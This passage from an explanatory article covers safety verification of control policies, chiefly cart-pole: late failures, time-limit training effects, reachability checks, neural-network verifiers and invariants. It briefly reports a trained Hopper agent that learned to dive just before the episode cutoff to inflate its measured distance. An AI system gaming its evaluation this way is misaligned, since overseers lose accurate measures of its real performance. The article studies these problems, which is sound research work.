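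The audit also does not list the policies' returns, so readers cannot tell how many of them would have met a solved criterion. The walking tasks reward speed, so a fast gait that sometimes ends in a fall can outscore a slow one that never does. On cart-pole, the return measures only survival, so d3 and d10 are clearer evidence against using a high average as a test of safety.

Training with an explicit safety limit does not always eliminate violations either. Curcio and colleagues collected published results for eight algorithms designed to respect such limits, on six robot tasks with a maximum speed. In 46 of the 48 combinations, the average violation was above zero. These algorithms try to keep expected violations below a threshold, a weak safety property that allows occasional violations.

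### Failures late in the episode

A policy can also pass because it fails only after the test episodes end. These failures may occur from every start state, and drawing more episodes of the same length will not reveal them.

One cause is slow drift of the cart. The faster it drifts from the centre, the sooner it passes the 2.4-unit limit.

| Steady drift, units per second | Step at which the cart leaves the track | Result on v0 (200 steps) | Result on v1 (500 steps) |
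|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | Perfect score | Fails with a mean of 240 |
| 0.25 | 480 | Perfect score | Passes with a mean of 480 |
| 0.2 | 600 | Perfect score | Perfect score |

A growing oscillation has the same effect. Suppose the pole first swings by 0.05 radians (about 2.9 degrees) and the swing grows by 0.25% each step. After 500 steps, the pole is swinging by about 10 degrees and the policy has a perfect score. The pole passes the 12-degree limit at about step 574.

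#### A tree that balances the pole forever and still loses the cart

A cart-pole policy can fail because the cart drifts, even when someone has proved that the policy never drops the pole. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) used VIPER to make a five-node cart-pole tree and proved, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, that it keeps the pole close to vertical for unlimited time. The tree, printed in slides by Schilling and colleagues, pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and right otherwise. It does not use the cart's position or velocity.

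No such tree can satisfy unbounded safety on the standard task. The track is frictionless, so the cart's position and velocity do not affect how the pole moves or how the cart accelerates. Two start states in the standard box can be identical except that one cart moves left at 0.05 units per second and the other moves right at the same speed. The pole moves the same way in both episodes, so the tree makes the same pushes, and the distance between the carts grows by 0.1 units per second. After 48 seconds, or 2,400 steps, the carts are 4.8 units apart, which is the full width of the track, so at least one of them must leave it by the next step.

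The proof by Schilling and colleagues is still correct, because its safety property limits only the pole's angle. A 500-step test might not reveal the problem with the cart, because at step 500 the two carts are only one unit apart and both may still be well inside the track.

#### What training leaves out after the time limit

Training usually stops episodes at the same step as the test. A policy that drifts at 0.2 units per second then gets the maximum return in both, so it scores no worse than a policy that stays in the centre. A policy also loses no reward for ending an episode in a state where no action could keep the pole from falling.

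*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the objective stops at a time limit, an agent can gain by taking risks just before it. The paper's simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the penalties begin.

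The simulated Hopper robot earns reward for travelling forward. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent to control it in 300-step episodes, giving the agent the remaining time as an extra input. The agent learned to hop forward and then dive just before the end. The dive increases the measured distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

A standard cart-pole policy has no clock among its inputs and earns nothing for a final lunge, so it has neither the means nor the reason to learn such a dive. For cart-pole the more relevant problem is how many algorithms treat the end of an episode. They estimate the value V(s) of each state, meaning the future reward to expect from it. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state toward a target:

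> if the episode continues: r + γV(s′)
> if the episode has ended in failure: r

The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to use the same learning target for an episode that ran out of time as for one that ended in failure. Training then counts no future reward after the final state, whether the pole is upright or falling.

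Pardo and colleagues' remedy is to keep the term γV(s′) when an episode ends only because it reached the time limit. With this change, a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. The remedy relies on accurate value estimates, however, and they recommend varied start states so that the agent experiences enough situations.

Discounting weakens the training signal from distant failures, even when the algorithm handles time limits correctly. With γ = 0.99, which König and colleagues used on cart-pole, a reward 400 steps (eight seconds) away has a weight of 0.99^400, or 1.8%, so a small drift that will take the cart off the track eight seconds later barely lowers the estimated value of the current state.

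#### Evidence from cart-pole

The retraining by König and colleagues gives indirect evidence that the cut-off matters. They ended the retraining episodes at step 200 but measured return over 500 steps, and they name this difference as a likely reason mean return fell from 496 to 423. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the mean fell only to 477 in a comparison group that had the same cut-off but practised only from ordinary start states. The median return stayed high, at 492 for the first group and 500 for the comparison group, so a minority of policies account for most of the loss.

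In their search for real failures, König and colleagues show that d3 and d10 fail at some point between step 11 and step 200, but they do not give the exact steps. The drift calculation and the argument about the five-node tree show that a policy with a perfect 500-step score can still fail later. Neither shows how often ordinary training produces such policies.

Longer test episodes are the direct way to look for late failures. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, ran cart-pole for up to 10,000 steps, 20 times the usual limit. Their program searches all decision trees up to a given size whose questions use thresholds from a fixed list, and returns the best one. With several start states, it judges a tree by its worst episode, so long episodes cannot compensate for short ones. Some of the trees it found kept the pole up for all 10,000 steps.

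A run of that length exposes any drift faster than 0.012 units per second, but only from the start states in the sample. Demirović and colleagues used one random start in some experiments and 100 in others, and their guarantee that no better tree exists covers only those starts. The search also selects the winning tree and scores it on the same starts. It had about 2.2 million candidate trees of depth two. If one of them survived from all 100 starts, dividing the permitted 5% error among the candidates would give an upper bound of 16% on its failure rate, compared with 2.95% for a policy fixed before the test.

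## Checking every start state for a fixed number of steps

A simulated episode tests a single start state, however long it runs. Reachability analysis covers a whole region of start states at once. At each step, it computes the reachable set, which is every state that the policy and its environment can arrive at from that region, and checks whether it stays inside the safe set. If it does for all of the first n steps, the policy satisfies bounded safety for that region over n steps.

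The exact reachable set usually becomes too complicated to store after a few steps, so checkers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this larger set contains no failure, the policy is proved safe for those steps. A failure in the larger set may be a false alarm, because it may be a state that no real rollout reaches.

### The algorithm

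The checker that König and colleagues built for decision trees represents states as boxes. A box gives every state variable a lowest and a highest value. The check begins with one box, the start region, and then repeats four operations:

1. Cut each box along the tree's thresholds, so that every piece lies inside one leaf and has one action.
2. Push each piece through the physics with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges in place of single numbers. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. The result is a new box that contains every possible next state.
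3. Drop any box that duplicates another or lies inside another, provided that the same action produced both.
4. Test whether any remaining box extends outside the safe set. If one does, stop and report a violation.

In symbols, one round is

> Sᵢ₊₁ = Reduce( { f̂(b ∩ Rⱼ, aⱼ) : b ∈ Sᵢ, j = 1, …, L } )

Here Sᵢ is the collection of boxes after i steps, L is the number of leaves, Rⱼ is the region of leaf j, and aⱼ is its action. The function f̂ is the interval version of the physics, and Reduce is the third operation. Dropping a box that lies inside a larger one loses no reachable states, because every state reachable from the smaller box is also reachable from the larger one.

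If a box first leaves the safe set at step 64, the policy has 63 verified safe steps. For a task with a goal, such as MountainCarContinuous, the checker removes each box once it lies entirely inside the goal, and the policy passes if no boxes are left at the horizon.

### One step of cart-pole

Consider a tree with one question, which pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most 0 and right otherwise. The start box has all four variables between −0.05 and 0.05, and the question cuts it into two halves. In the half where the tree pushes right, the angle lies between 0 and 0.05. Gymnasium's physics adds 0.02 times the velocity to the position, and 0.02 times the angular velocity to the angle:

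> new position = [−0.05, 0.05] + 0.02 × [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.051, 0.051]
> new angle = [0, 0.05] + 0.02 × [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.001, 0.051]

The push also adds about 0.195 to the cart's velocity and subtracts between 0.277 and 0.293 from the pole's angular velocity, depending on the angle.

| Variable | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.051 to 0.051 |
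| Cart velocity | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.144 to 0.245 |
| Pole angle | 0 to 0.05 | −0.001 to 0.051 |
| Angular velocity | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.343 to −0.226 |

The left-leaning half gives the mirror image. Both boxes are well inside the limits of 2.4 units and 0.2094 radians, so the tree is verified safe for one step. Both boxes' angle ranges also extend slightly past the tree's threshold of 0, so at the next step the checker splits each box again and has four to follow.

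The new box contains states that no rollout reaches, because a box stores the range of each variable separately and loses the correlations between them. For example, a cart at position 0.051 must have started at 0.05 while moving right at 0.05 units per second, so its velocity is now about 0.245. But the box also includes a cart at 0.051 with a velocity of 0.144, which would have started at 0.052, outside the start region, while moving left.

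The next cut adds to the error. The tree pushes left in the thin slice of the box where the angle is between −0.001 and 0. Only poles that were already rotating left can be in that slice, and their angular velocities now lie between −0.343 and −0.293. The computed slice keeps the whole range up to −0.226, so the checker also has to follow states that no real rollout reaches, and these take up more than half of the slice's range of angular velocities.

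### Boxes and zonotopes

A zonotope is a shape that can store some of these correlations. It has a centre c and a list of directions g₁, …, gₘ, called generators, and contains every point of the form

> c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ, with each ξ between −1 and 1

A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. In the example, the generators for position and velocity are (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). Moving the cart for one step turns the second generator into (0.001, 0.05), and the set becomes a slanted parallelogram. A position of 0.051 then occurs only with the highest velocity, as in the true physics.

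Zonotopes pass through linear updates without error, but cutting one at a tree's threshold usually leaves parts that are not zonotopes, so the checker must enclose each part in a larger zonotope. Boxes can be cut exactly, but updating them introduces error. König and colleagues chose boxes for cart-pole, where the policies switch actions often and the checker has to cut many times. They chose zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where position and velocity strongly affect each other. To save memory, they limited each zonotope to 24 generators by replacing the smallest generators with a box.

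### False alarms and the horizon

Enclosing each new set in a simpler shape adds a little excess, which the next step enlarges. This is known as the wrapping effect. For example, suppose a square turns by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. The next step turns that box, so the box around it has to be larger still. After eight steps, the computed box is 16 times as wide as the square, although the square is back where it began. A longer horizon therefore makes false alarms more likely.

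König and colleagues measured the excess on cart-pole. They drew 18,581 boxes at random from their checks of seven policies, ran each through the interval physics, and compared the result with the smallest box containing the true next states. The median excess was at most 0.02% of the box's width in every variable. An excess of 0.02% at each of 200 steps would compound to about 4%.

That figure understates the total error because it measures only the error of the interval arithmetic. It leaves out the error from losing correlations, which makes even the smallest box around a slanted set include unreachable states. König and colleagues also describe how a tiny excess can push a box slightly over a threshold. The checker then cuts off an extra piece and follows it under an action that the policy would never have taken there.

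In the test described earlier, splitting part of the start region removed the first apparent violation in 16 of 21 cases. That result includes all these effects. Splitting helps because smaller boxes lose less correlation and are less likely to straddle a threshold. Those 16 violations were false alarms, but the other five may have been real.

Dividing the start region into smaller boxes is the usual remedy for false alarms, but the number of boxes to check rises steeply with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of cart-pole's four variables gives 16 boxes, and dividing each range into ten gives 10,000. For a system with 12 variables, halving each range gives 4,096.

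The start states of MountainCarContinuous are easy to divide because every episode starts at rest and only the car's starting position varies. König and colleagues divided the range of positions into 16,384 intervals for their main experiments. To count false alarms, they used 1,024 wider intervals and simulated 1,024 episodes from each. Across six policies, 2,737 intervals had no proof, and 98.6% of those contained an episode that missed the goal. An "unsafe" verdict is therefore much better evidence of a real failure on this task than on cart-pole.

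### Why the cart-pole proofs stop before step 200

Cutting can multiply the number of boxes at every step. A tree with ℓ leaves can cut one box into as many as ℓ pieces, and each piece can straddle the thresholds again after the next step. Schilling and colleagues give the resulting worst case for k steps:

> number of sets ≤ ℓᵏ

For a tree with two leaves and a horizon of 200 steps, the bound is about 10⁶⁰.

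A machine runs out of memory long before that. König and colleagues ran their cart-pole checks on an Nvidia H200 processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. A four-dimensional box takes eight numbers, or 32 bytes at the precision they used, so about 4.4 billion boxes would fit. If every box split in two at every step, the memory would be full after 32 steps. Their proofs often go further because many boxes lie entirely inside one leaf and need no cut, and because the method drops boxes contained in other boxes.

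According to Schilling and colleagues, the amount of computation depends more on how many times the reachable sets partly cross a decision boundary than on the size of the tree. Cart-pole is difficult because its two fixed pushes keep rocking the pole across the policy's thresholds.

For 13 of the trees that König and colleagues trained, the checker ran out of memory before it found a violation. They left those trees out of their retraining experiments because retraining starts from a violation. In the experiments, 40 of 48 runs ended because the checker ran out of memory while checking an improved tree. For those runs, the number of verified steps is a lower bound, since the check stopped without finding a violation.

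Merging neighbouring boxes into a larger one would save memory, but the larger box would contain more unreachable states and cause false alarms sooner. König and colleagues never merge boxes, so their checker keeps its precision until the memory is full.

### Checking between control steps

Gymnasium computes the cart-pole's state only at multiples of 0.02 seconds, so checking every step covers everything the simulator does. A physical cart also moves between steps, so the same check can miss a failure. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a four-rotor drone that has to stay inside a corridor. The drone can be inside the corridor every time the policy acts and still leave it briefly in between.

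How far the system can exceed a limit between steps depends on the control period. In cart-pole, if the pole is exactly at the 12-degree limit at two consecutive steps, and the push slows it and turns it back between them, the pole exceeds the limit by about 0.03 degrees. The overshoot grows with the square of the period, so the same acceleration would produce 100 times as much overshoot at the quadrotor's period of 0.2 seconds, which is ten times as long.

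Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models to check continuous time. A Taylor model describes a set by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In their example, the polynomial x² − x + 1 with an error between −0.5 and 0.5, for x between −1 and 1, covers all values from 0.25 to 3.5. Because the polynomial can include several variables and time, it preserves correlations between them that a box would lose.

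For each control period, the method computes a Taylor model of the motion under one fixed action. Evaluating the model over the whole period gives a set that contains every state reached during that period, and the method compares this set with the safe set. Evaluating the model at the end of the period gives the states in which the policy chooses its next action. If those states lie on both sides of a threshold, the method encloses them in a box and cuts the box at the threshold. It skips the cut when all the leaves involved have the same action. Schilling and colleagues identify these cuts as the main source of error.

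Their cart-pole check followed the five-node tree for 25 control periods, or half a second, and took less than a minute on a laptop. An argument based on repeated sets extended the result to unlimited time. They gave the same problem, without information about the tree structure, to JuliaReach, a general reachability tool. It analysed the first four control periods in 22 seconds and stalled in the fifth, when it first had to cut a set.

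On the quadrotor, the method verified a 177-node tree for the whole start region at once in under seven minutes. The tree imitates a neural network that other researchers had already verified, but they had to divide the start region into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down.

#### The worst case

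Better engineering probably can't make every such check fast. Schilling and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree-controlled system reaches a goal within a given number of steps, without entering a forbidden region, is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and computer scientists generally expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any of them.

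The result holds even when each action only adds a fixed amount to each state variable. The proof builds a tree that simulates a computer with limited memory. The state variables store the contents of the memory, the position of the reading head and the computer's internal state. The tree's questions identify the current symbol, and the action in the leaf writes its replacement. Each control step carries out one step of the program, and the system reaches its goal if the program accepts its input. A fast checker for all trees could therefore also quickly determine whether such a program accepts its input.

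This is a worst-case result. The construction needs a new state variable for every memory cell, whereas cart-pole has only four. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

### Neural network policies

A neural network has no box-shaped leaves to cut along, so the checker needs another way to find out what the network can output within a box. The most common networks consist of layers of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs y = z if z is positive and y = 0 otherwise.

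Mixed-integer programming can represent such a unit exactly. Suppose z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A switch variable a, which must be 0 or 1, then gives

> y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and when a = 0, they force y to be 0. With the input region and the unsafe outputs added as constraints, a general solver can search for an input in the region that produces an unsafe output. If the solver shows that none exists, the network is correct on the whole region. The search is difficult when there are many switches, since a network with 300 undecided units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of switch settings. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard.

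Bound propagation is much faster but inexact. It computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. Plain interval arithmetic loses correlations inside the network just as it does in the physics. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Linear bounds avoid this by expressing the limits of each unit as straight-line functions of the input, so that the two copies of x cancel. For a ReLU unit that could be on or off, they are

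> αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

Branch and bound starts with fast bounds and splits the problem when they are too loose to decide. The checker then computes tighter bounds for each part. It can divide the input region or treat one unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. Repeating this eventually settles the question for ReLU networks, but in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially.

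The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, uses all three techniques. It adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent, applies branch and bound when those bounds are too loose, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

#### Putting the network back in the loop

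These techniques bound one evaluation of the network, but bounded safety on cart-pole involves up to 500 evaluations in a row, with the physics in between. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the direct approach, which treats the network and one step of physics as a single computation. The tool computes bounds on the next state that hold for every starting state in a box, and those bounds become the input for the next step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles continuous time by alternating linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the physics. It holds the action constant between control steps.

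Working step by step discards correlations between variables and across time, as in the cart-pole example. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop methods often had large over-approximation errors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) preserves more of these correlations by carrying linear bounds through all the steps, so the bounds on a late state are still functions of the start state. The method first runs a quick pass with plain intervals to get the ranges that the linear bounds need.

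Networks have one advantage over trees. Many output a force on a continuous scale, and Schilling and colleagues point out that they usually give similar forces in similar states. The checker can then follow a box of states without splitting it. This advantage disappears if the network has to choose between two fixed pushes, as in standard cart-pole. Near the point where the choice changes, the checker must split the box or follow both actions.

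### What current tools can prove

Two annual competitions show the present scale. VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation, and the neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP tests them in a closed loop.

The 2026 VNN-COMP ranked 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and Vibecheck came second. Two Stony Brook University researchers produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

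The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for that network let only one pixel vary, and smaller networks can be harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers trained to be robust and easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and left 2,994 undecided.

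Closed-loop tools work at a far smaller scale. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 systems. The controllers had at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems had at most 12 state variables. The tools proved essentially the same properties as in 2025, though JuliaReach was several times faster on some of them. The table shows the harder cases for three of the tools.

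| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Not proved | Proved in 67 seconds | Proved in 14 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Proved in 33 seconds | Proved in 58 minutes | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved in 7 minutes | Proved in 2 minutes | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved in 2 seconds | Proved in 22 seconds | Proved in 8 seconds |
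| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Cart-pole, reduced start region | Proved in 4 minutes | Not proved | Not proved |

For the double pendulum and the quadrotor, one tool found a proof where another was inconclusive, so a missing proof is often due to the method rather than the policy. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only after its users made the start ranges 100 times narrower, while CROWN-Reach proved it for the full ranges by dividing them into 1,024 parts. In the docking task, CORA's simulated rollouts look stable, but the set of reachable states it computes keeps growing until it is too large to be useful.

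The two navigation controllers have the same size and task but were trained differently. The robust one was trained on whole sets of possible states rather than single states. CROWN-Reach had to split the start region into 640 parts for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one, so the choice of training method can make a policy much easier to verify.

In the competition's version of cart-pole, unlike Gymnasium's, the controller sets the cart's acceleration on a continuous scale, and the task is to bring the cart and pole almost to rest at the centre within eight seconds and hold them there until the tenth. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions, as many as in a full CartPole-v1 episode. Only CORA proved the property, after its users had shrunk the start range of every variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.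 Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the tools' estimates too loose.

The CORA controller can apply gentle corrections, which shrink the set of possible states as the pole settles. A policy that must choose between two full-strength pushes at each step never lets the pole settle, so the checker has to keep cutting the set into smaller pieces. Because of this difference, CORA's 500-decision proof and the shorter proofs by König and colleagues do not show that networks are easier to verify than trees.

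### What a proof assumes

A reachability proof applies to a real system only to the extent that its equations describe that system. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while deployed systems face disturbances and conditions that change over time. A checker can allow for known errors by adding them to each step as intervals, but wider intervals cause false alarms sooner.

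Small modelling choices can change whether a controller passes. In the competition's single-pendulum task, the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the pendulum enters the safe range in time and stays there. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously. When the controller was modelled that way, a simulated run from one corner of the start region failed to reach the safe range in time.

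Copying the equations can also introduce errors. In the cart-pole equations that Schilling and colleagues print in their appendix, the formula for the pole's acceleration has a different denominator from Gymnasium's. Near the upright position, this difference makes the pole respond about 45% more weakly to a push. If their program uses the printed formula, their proof applies to a pole that behaves differently from the one in the benchmark.

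The checker must also account for rounding in its own arithmetic, because a bound rounded in the wrong direction could leave out a reachable state. König and colleagues round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so their proofs remain valid. Even so, two versions of the same policy, one with redundant branches removed, sometimes had slightly different numbers of verified steps because of rounding near the thresholds.

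Not every tool takes this care, and any tool may contain bugs. SobolBox, an entrant in the VNN-COMP contest, reports that a property holds when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its problems have known answers or hidden counterexamples that expose faulty tools. Until 2026, it accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits, within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this allowed one tool to correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it.

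A correct proof also doesn't help if it proves the wrong property. The competition's cart-pole property restricts the cart and pole only between the eighth and tenth seconds, so a controller could satisfy it even after letting the pole swing far to one side in the first few seconds, which Gymnasium would count as a failure.

The proof also holds only for the number of steps checked, so a 200-step proof on cart-pole does not rule out a slow drift that takes the cart off the track later.

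## Proving safety for unlimited time

A proof that covers n steps places no restriction on step n + 1. A system with one state variable is enough to show this. Suppose a number x doubles at every step unless the policy pushes it back:

> new x = 2x + u

The policy chooses the push u = −1.6x, but its motor cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. The system fails if x reaches 2 or −2. While x is between −0.625 and 0.625, each step shrinks it to 0.4x. For larger positive x, the motor is at its limit and the new x is 2x − 1. If x is slightly above 1, its excess over 1 therefore doubles at every step. If rollouts start between −1.000001 and 1.000001, they are all safe for 19 steps, and the outermost ones fail at step 20.

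On realistic systems, the computed sets also become looser as the horizon grows. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-dosing system, gives this as the reason that closed-loop reachability tools cannot provide guarantees for unlimited time. Invariants avoid this problem because they don't require following the system forever.

### Sets that the policy never leaves

Suppose the start states lie between −0.8 and 0.8 instead. After one step, the state lies between −0.6 and 0.6, which is inside the original range. Every later step therefore starts from states that the calculation has already covered, so calculating one step is enough to prove the policy safe for unlimited time.

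The range from −0.8 to 0.8 is an invariant, a set of states that the policy never leaves once inside it. An invariant I proves unbounded safety if it contains every permitted start state and no unsafe state:

> S₀ ⊆ I
> I ⊆ Safe
> if s ∈ I, then the next state is also in I

Reachability analysis can find such a set as it runs. Write Xₖ for the set it computes at step k. If every newly computed state lies in the sets already covered, so that

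> Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁

then the union on the right is an invariant, and the analysis has reached what computer scientists call a fixpoint. If the union is also safe, the policy is safe forever. The argument still works when the sets are over-approximations, because each one contains every true successor of the set before it.

The shape chosen for these sets matters more here than in a bounded check. A loose shape may include unsafe states that no rollout reaches, but with a tight one the sets may keep covering new states, so that the analysis never reaches a fixpoint.

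### Choosing a shape for cart-pole

Bacci and colleagues handled this trade-off by letting the user choose the shape. Their sets are unions of polyhedra, and a list of directions called a template fixes the possible orientations of the faces. Each polyhedron has one number d for each direction δ and contains the states s that satisfy δ · s ≤ d for every direction. Rectangles use only directions along the axes. Octagons also use directions that bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables.

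To compute the next set, the method solves an optimisation problem for each polyhedron, action and direction:

> maximise δ · s′
> subject to: s is in the polyhedron, the network rates action a highest in s, and s′ is the state that follows

The answer is the value of d for that face of the new polyhedron. The method encodes the network's ReLU units as mixed-integer constraints. For the non-linear parts of the physics, it divides their variables into a grid of small intervals, bounds the result in each cell with interval arithmetic, and adds more binary variables to select the cell.

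The standard shapes fail on their cruise-control task, in which one car follows another. Rectangles bound the two cars' positions separately, so the computed ranges soon overlap and cause a false alarm. Octagons avoid the false alarm by also bounding the gap, but they still bound each car's position. Because both cars keep moving forward, each new set lies further down the road than the last, and the analysis never reaches a fixpoint. Bacci and colleagues solved this with a template that bounds the gap and the difference in speed but not the absolute positions.

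Rectangles and octagons over all four variables also failed for every cart-pole agent. The template that worked was an octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity. No single rectangle can be an invariant, because it always has a corner where the pole leans furthest right and is still rotating right, and the next step from there leaves the rectangle. The octagon's diagonal faces can exclude that corner.

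Ignoring the cart's position removes a variable that might never settle into a repeating range, but it also means that the proof cannot limit the position. The network still receives the cart's position and velocity as inputs, so the method has to consider the network's action for every value of both. A network that steers the cart back to the centre could therefore fail the check because of positions the cart would never reach.

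#### How many agents they proved safe

Bacci and colleagues trained six cart-pole agents, using three reward functions and two time steps, the standard 0.02 seconds and 0.001 seconds. Episodes lasted up to 8,000 steps. Training was to stop when the mean return over the last 50 episodes reached 7,950, or after 20 million steps, so some agents may never have reached that mean. This threshold is much harder to meet than the benchmark's own. With a reward of 1 per step, it allows only 2,500 lost steps across the 50 episodes, so a single fall before step 5,500 is enough to miss it.

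They then checked each agent against both versions of the physics, using the standard start box and a limit of 300 seconds per check. The averages in the table cover only the successful proofs.

| Task | Agents proved safe | Average step of the fixpoint | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
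| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001-second steps | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02-second steps | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

On standard cart-pole, analyzing an average of 100 steps, or two seconds, was enough to prove that the successful agents never drop the pole.

The agents without a proof may still be safe. The method returns "inconclusive" when a computed set touches a failure, since the overlap may be a false alarm, and it also stops without a proof when time runs out. In each cart-pole row, three of the six agents had also trained with the other time step.

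The same caution applies to the drop from 20 to 5 agents when the cruise-control sensors are noisy. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the agents remain safe with noise, but their results show only that fewer could be proved safe, because noise also enlarges the computed sets.

The printed cruise-control numbers are also inconsistent. The following car starts 8 metres per second faster than the one ahead and can brake by only 1 metre per second each second, so it closes the gap by about 32 metres before the speeds match. The start ranges include gaps of 30 metres, from which no policy could avoid a crash. The experiments presumably used slightly different values.

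### A tree that balances forever

Schilling and colleagues used the same fixpoint argument to extend their 25-period check of the five-node cart-pole tree to unlimited time. They looked for repeated sets only immediately after cutting a set at one of the tree's thresholds, because the pieces are then boxes. It is easy to check whether one box lies inside others, which is hard to do with Taylor models.

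The main text gives the proved limit on the pole's angle as 0.06 degrees, but the unit must be radians, because the start angles already extend to 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) and the appendix gives the limit on the same scale. The proved limit is therefore about 3.4 degrees, well within the 12 degrees the benchmark allows. The proof also covers a second group of start states in which the pole rotates up to four times as fast as in the standard start box.

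The fixpoint exists only for the angle and angular velocity, the two variables the tree uses, so the proof does not rule out the cart drifting off the track.

### Agents with memory

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its action can depend on earlier observations. This helps when an agent cannot observe everything. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) trains cart-pole agents that observe the cart's position and the pole's angle but not the velocity of either. These agents have to infer motion from successive observations.

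An invariant for this kind of agent is a set of pairs of physical and hidden states, because two runs with the cart and pole in the same place can diverge later if their hidden states differ. Hosseini and colleagues search for an invariant in two ways. The first expands a set from the start states until it stops growing. The second starts with all possible pairs and repeatedly applies the policy and physics until every remaining pair satisfies the safety property.

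Their cart-pole property limits both the pole's angle and the cart's position, which must stay within one unit of the centre forever. They tried angle limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees on three networks:

- A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units balances the pole indefinitely. The program proved this for all four limits, in about 12 seconds or less each.
- A network with one layer of 16 units violates all four limits, and the program refuted each within three seconds.
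- For a network with one layer of 32 units, the program proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time, after 10,000 seconds, on the limits of 6 and 18 degrees.

The last result shows that we can infer little about a policy from a time-out. The program timed out on the limits of 6 and 18 degrees, but the network meets both, because the pole never leans more than 4.5 degrees.

These results may not carry over to Gymnasium's cart-pole. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the physics with a piecewise-linear approximation, and their program refuted the 9-degree limit for the small network after a single step. Under the standard physics, a pole that starts upright and almost at rest cannot lean 9 degrees after 0.02 seconds, so either their start states or their model must differ from the benchmark's.

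For tasks with a goal, the program can also prove that a policy fails. It searches for a run that returns to an earlier combination of physical and hidden state without reaching the goal. In a deterministic system, such a run repeats that loop forever.

### Why no method always succeeds

A search for a fixpoint may never end. No improvement in the algorithm can fully remove this possibility, because of an undecidability result that Schilling and colleagues prove for tree-controlled systems without a time limit.

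As in the proof for a fixed number of steps, the tree simulates a computer, here a two-counter machine. The machine can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, and stop. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether one of them will ever stop. Two state variables hold the counters, and a third holds the number of the current instruction. The controlled system reaches its goal exactly when the machine stops, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system will reach its goal.

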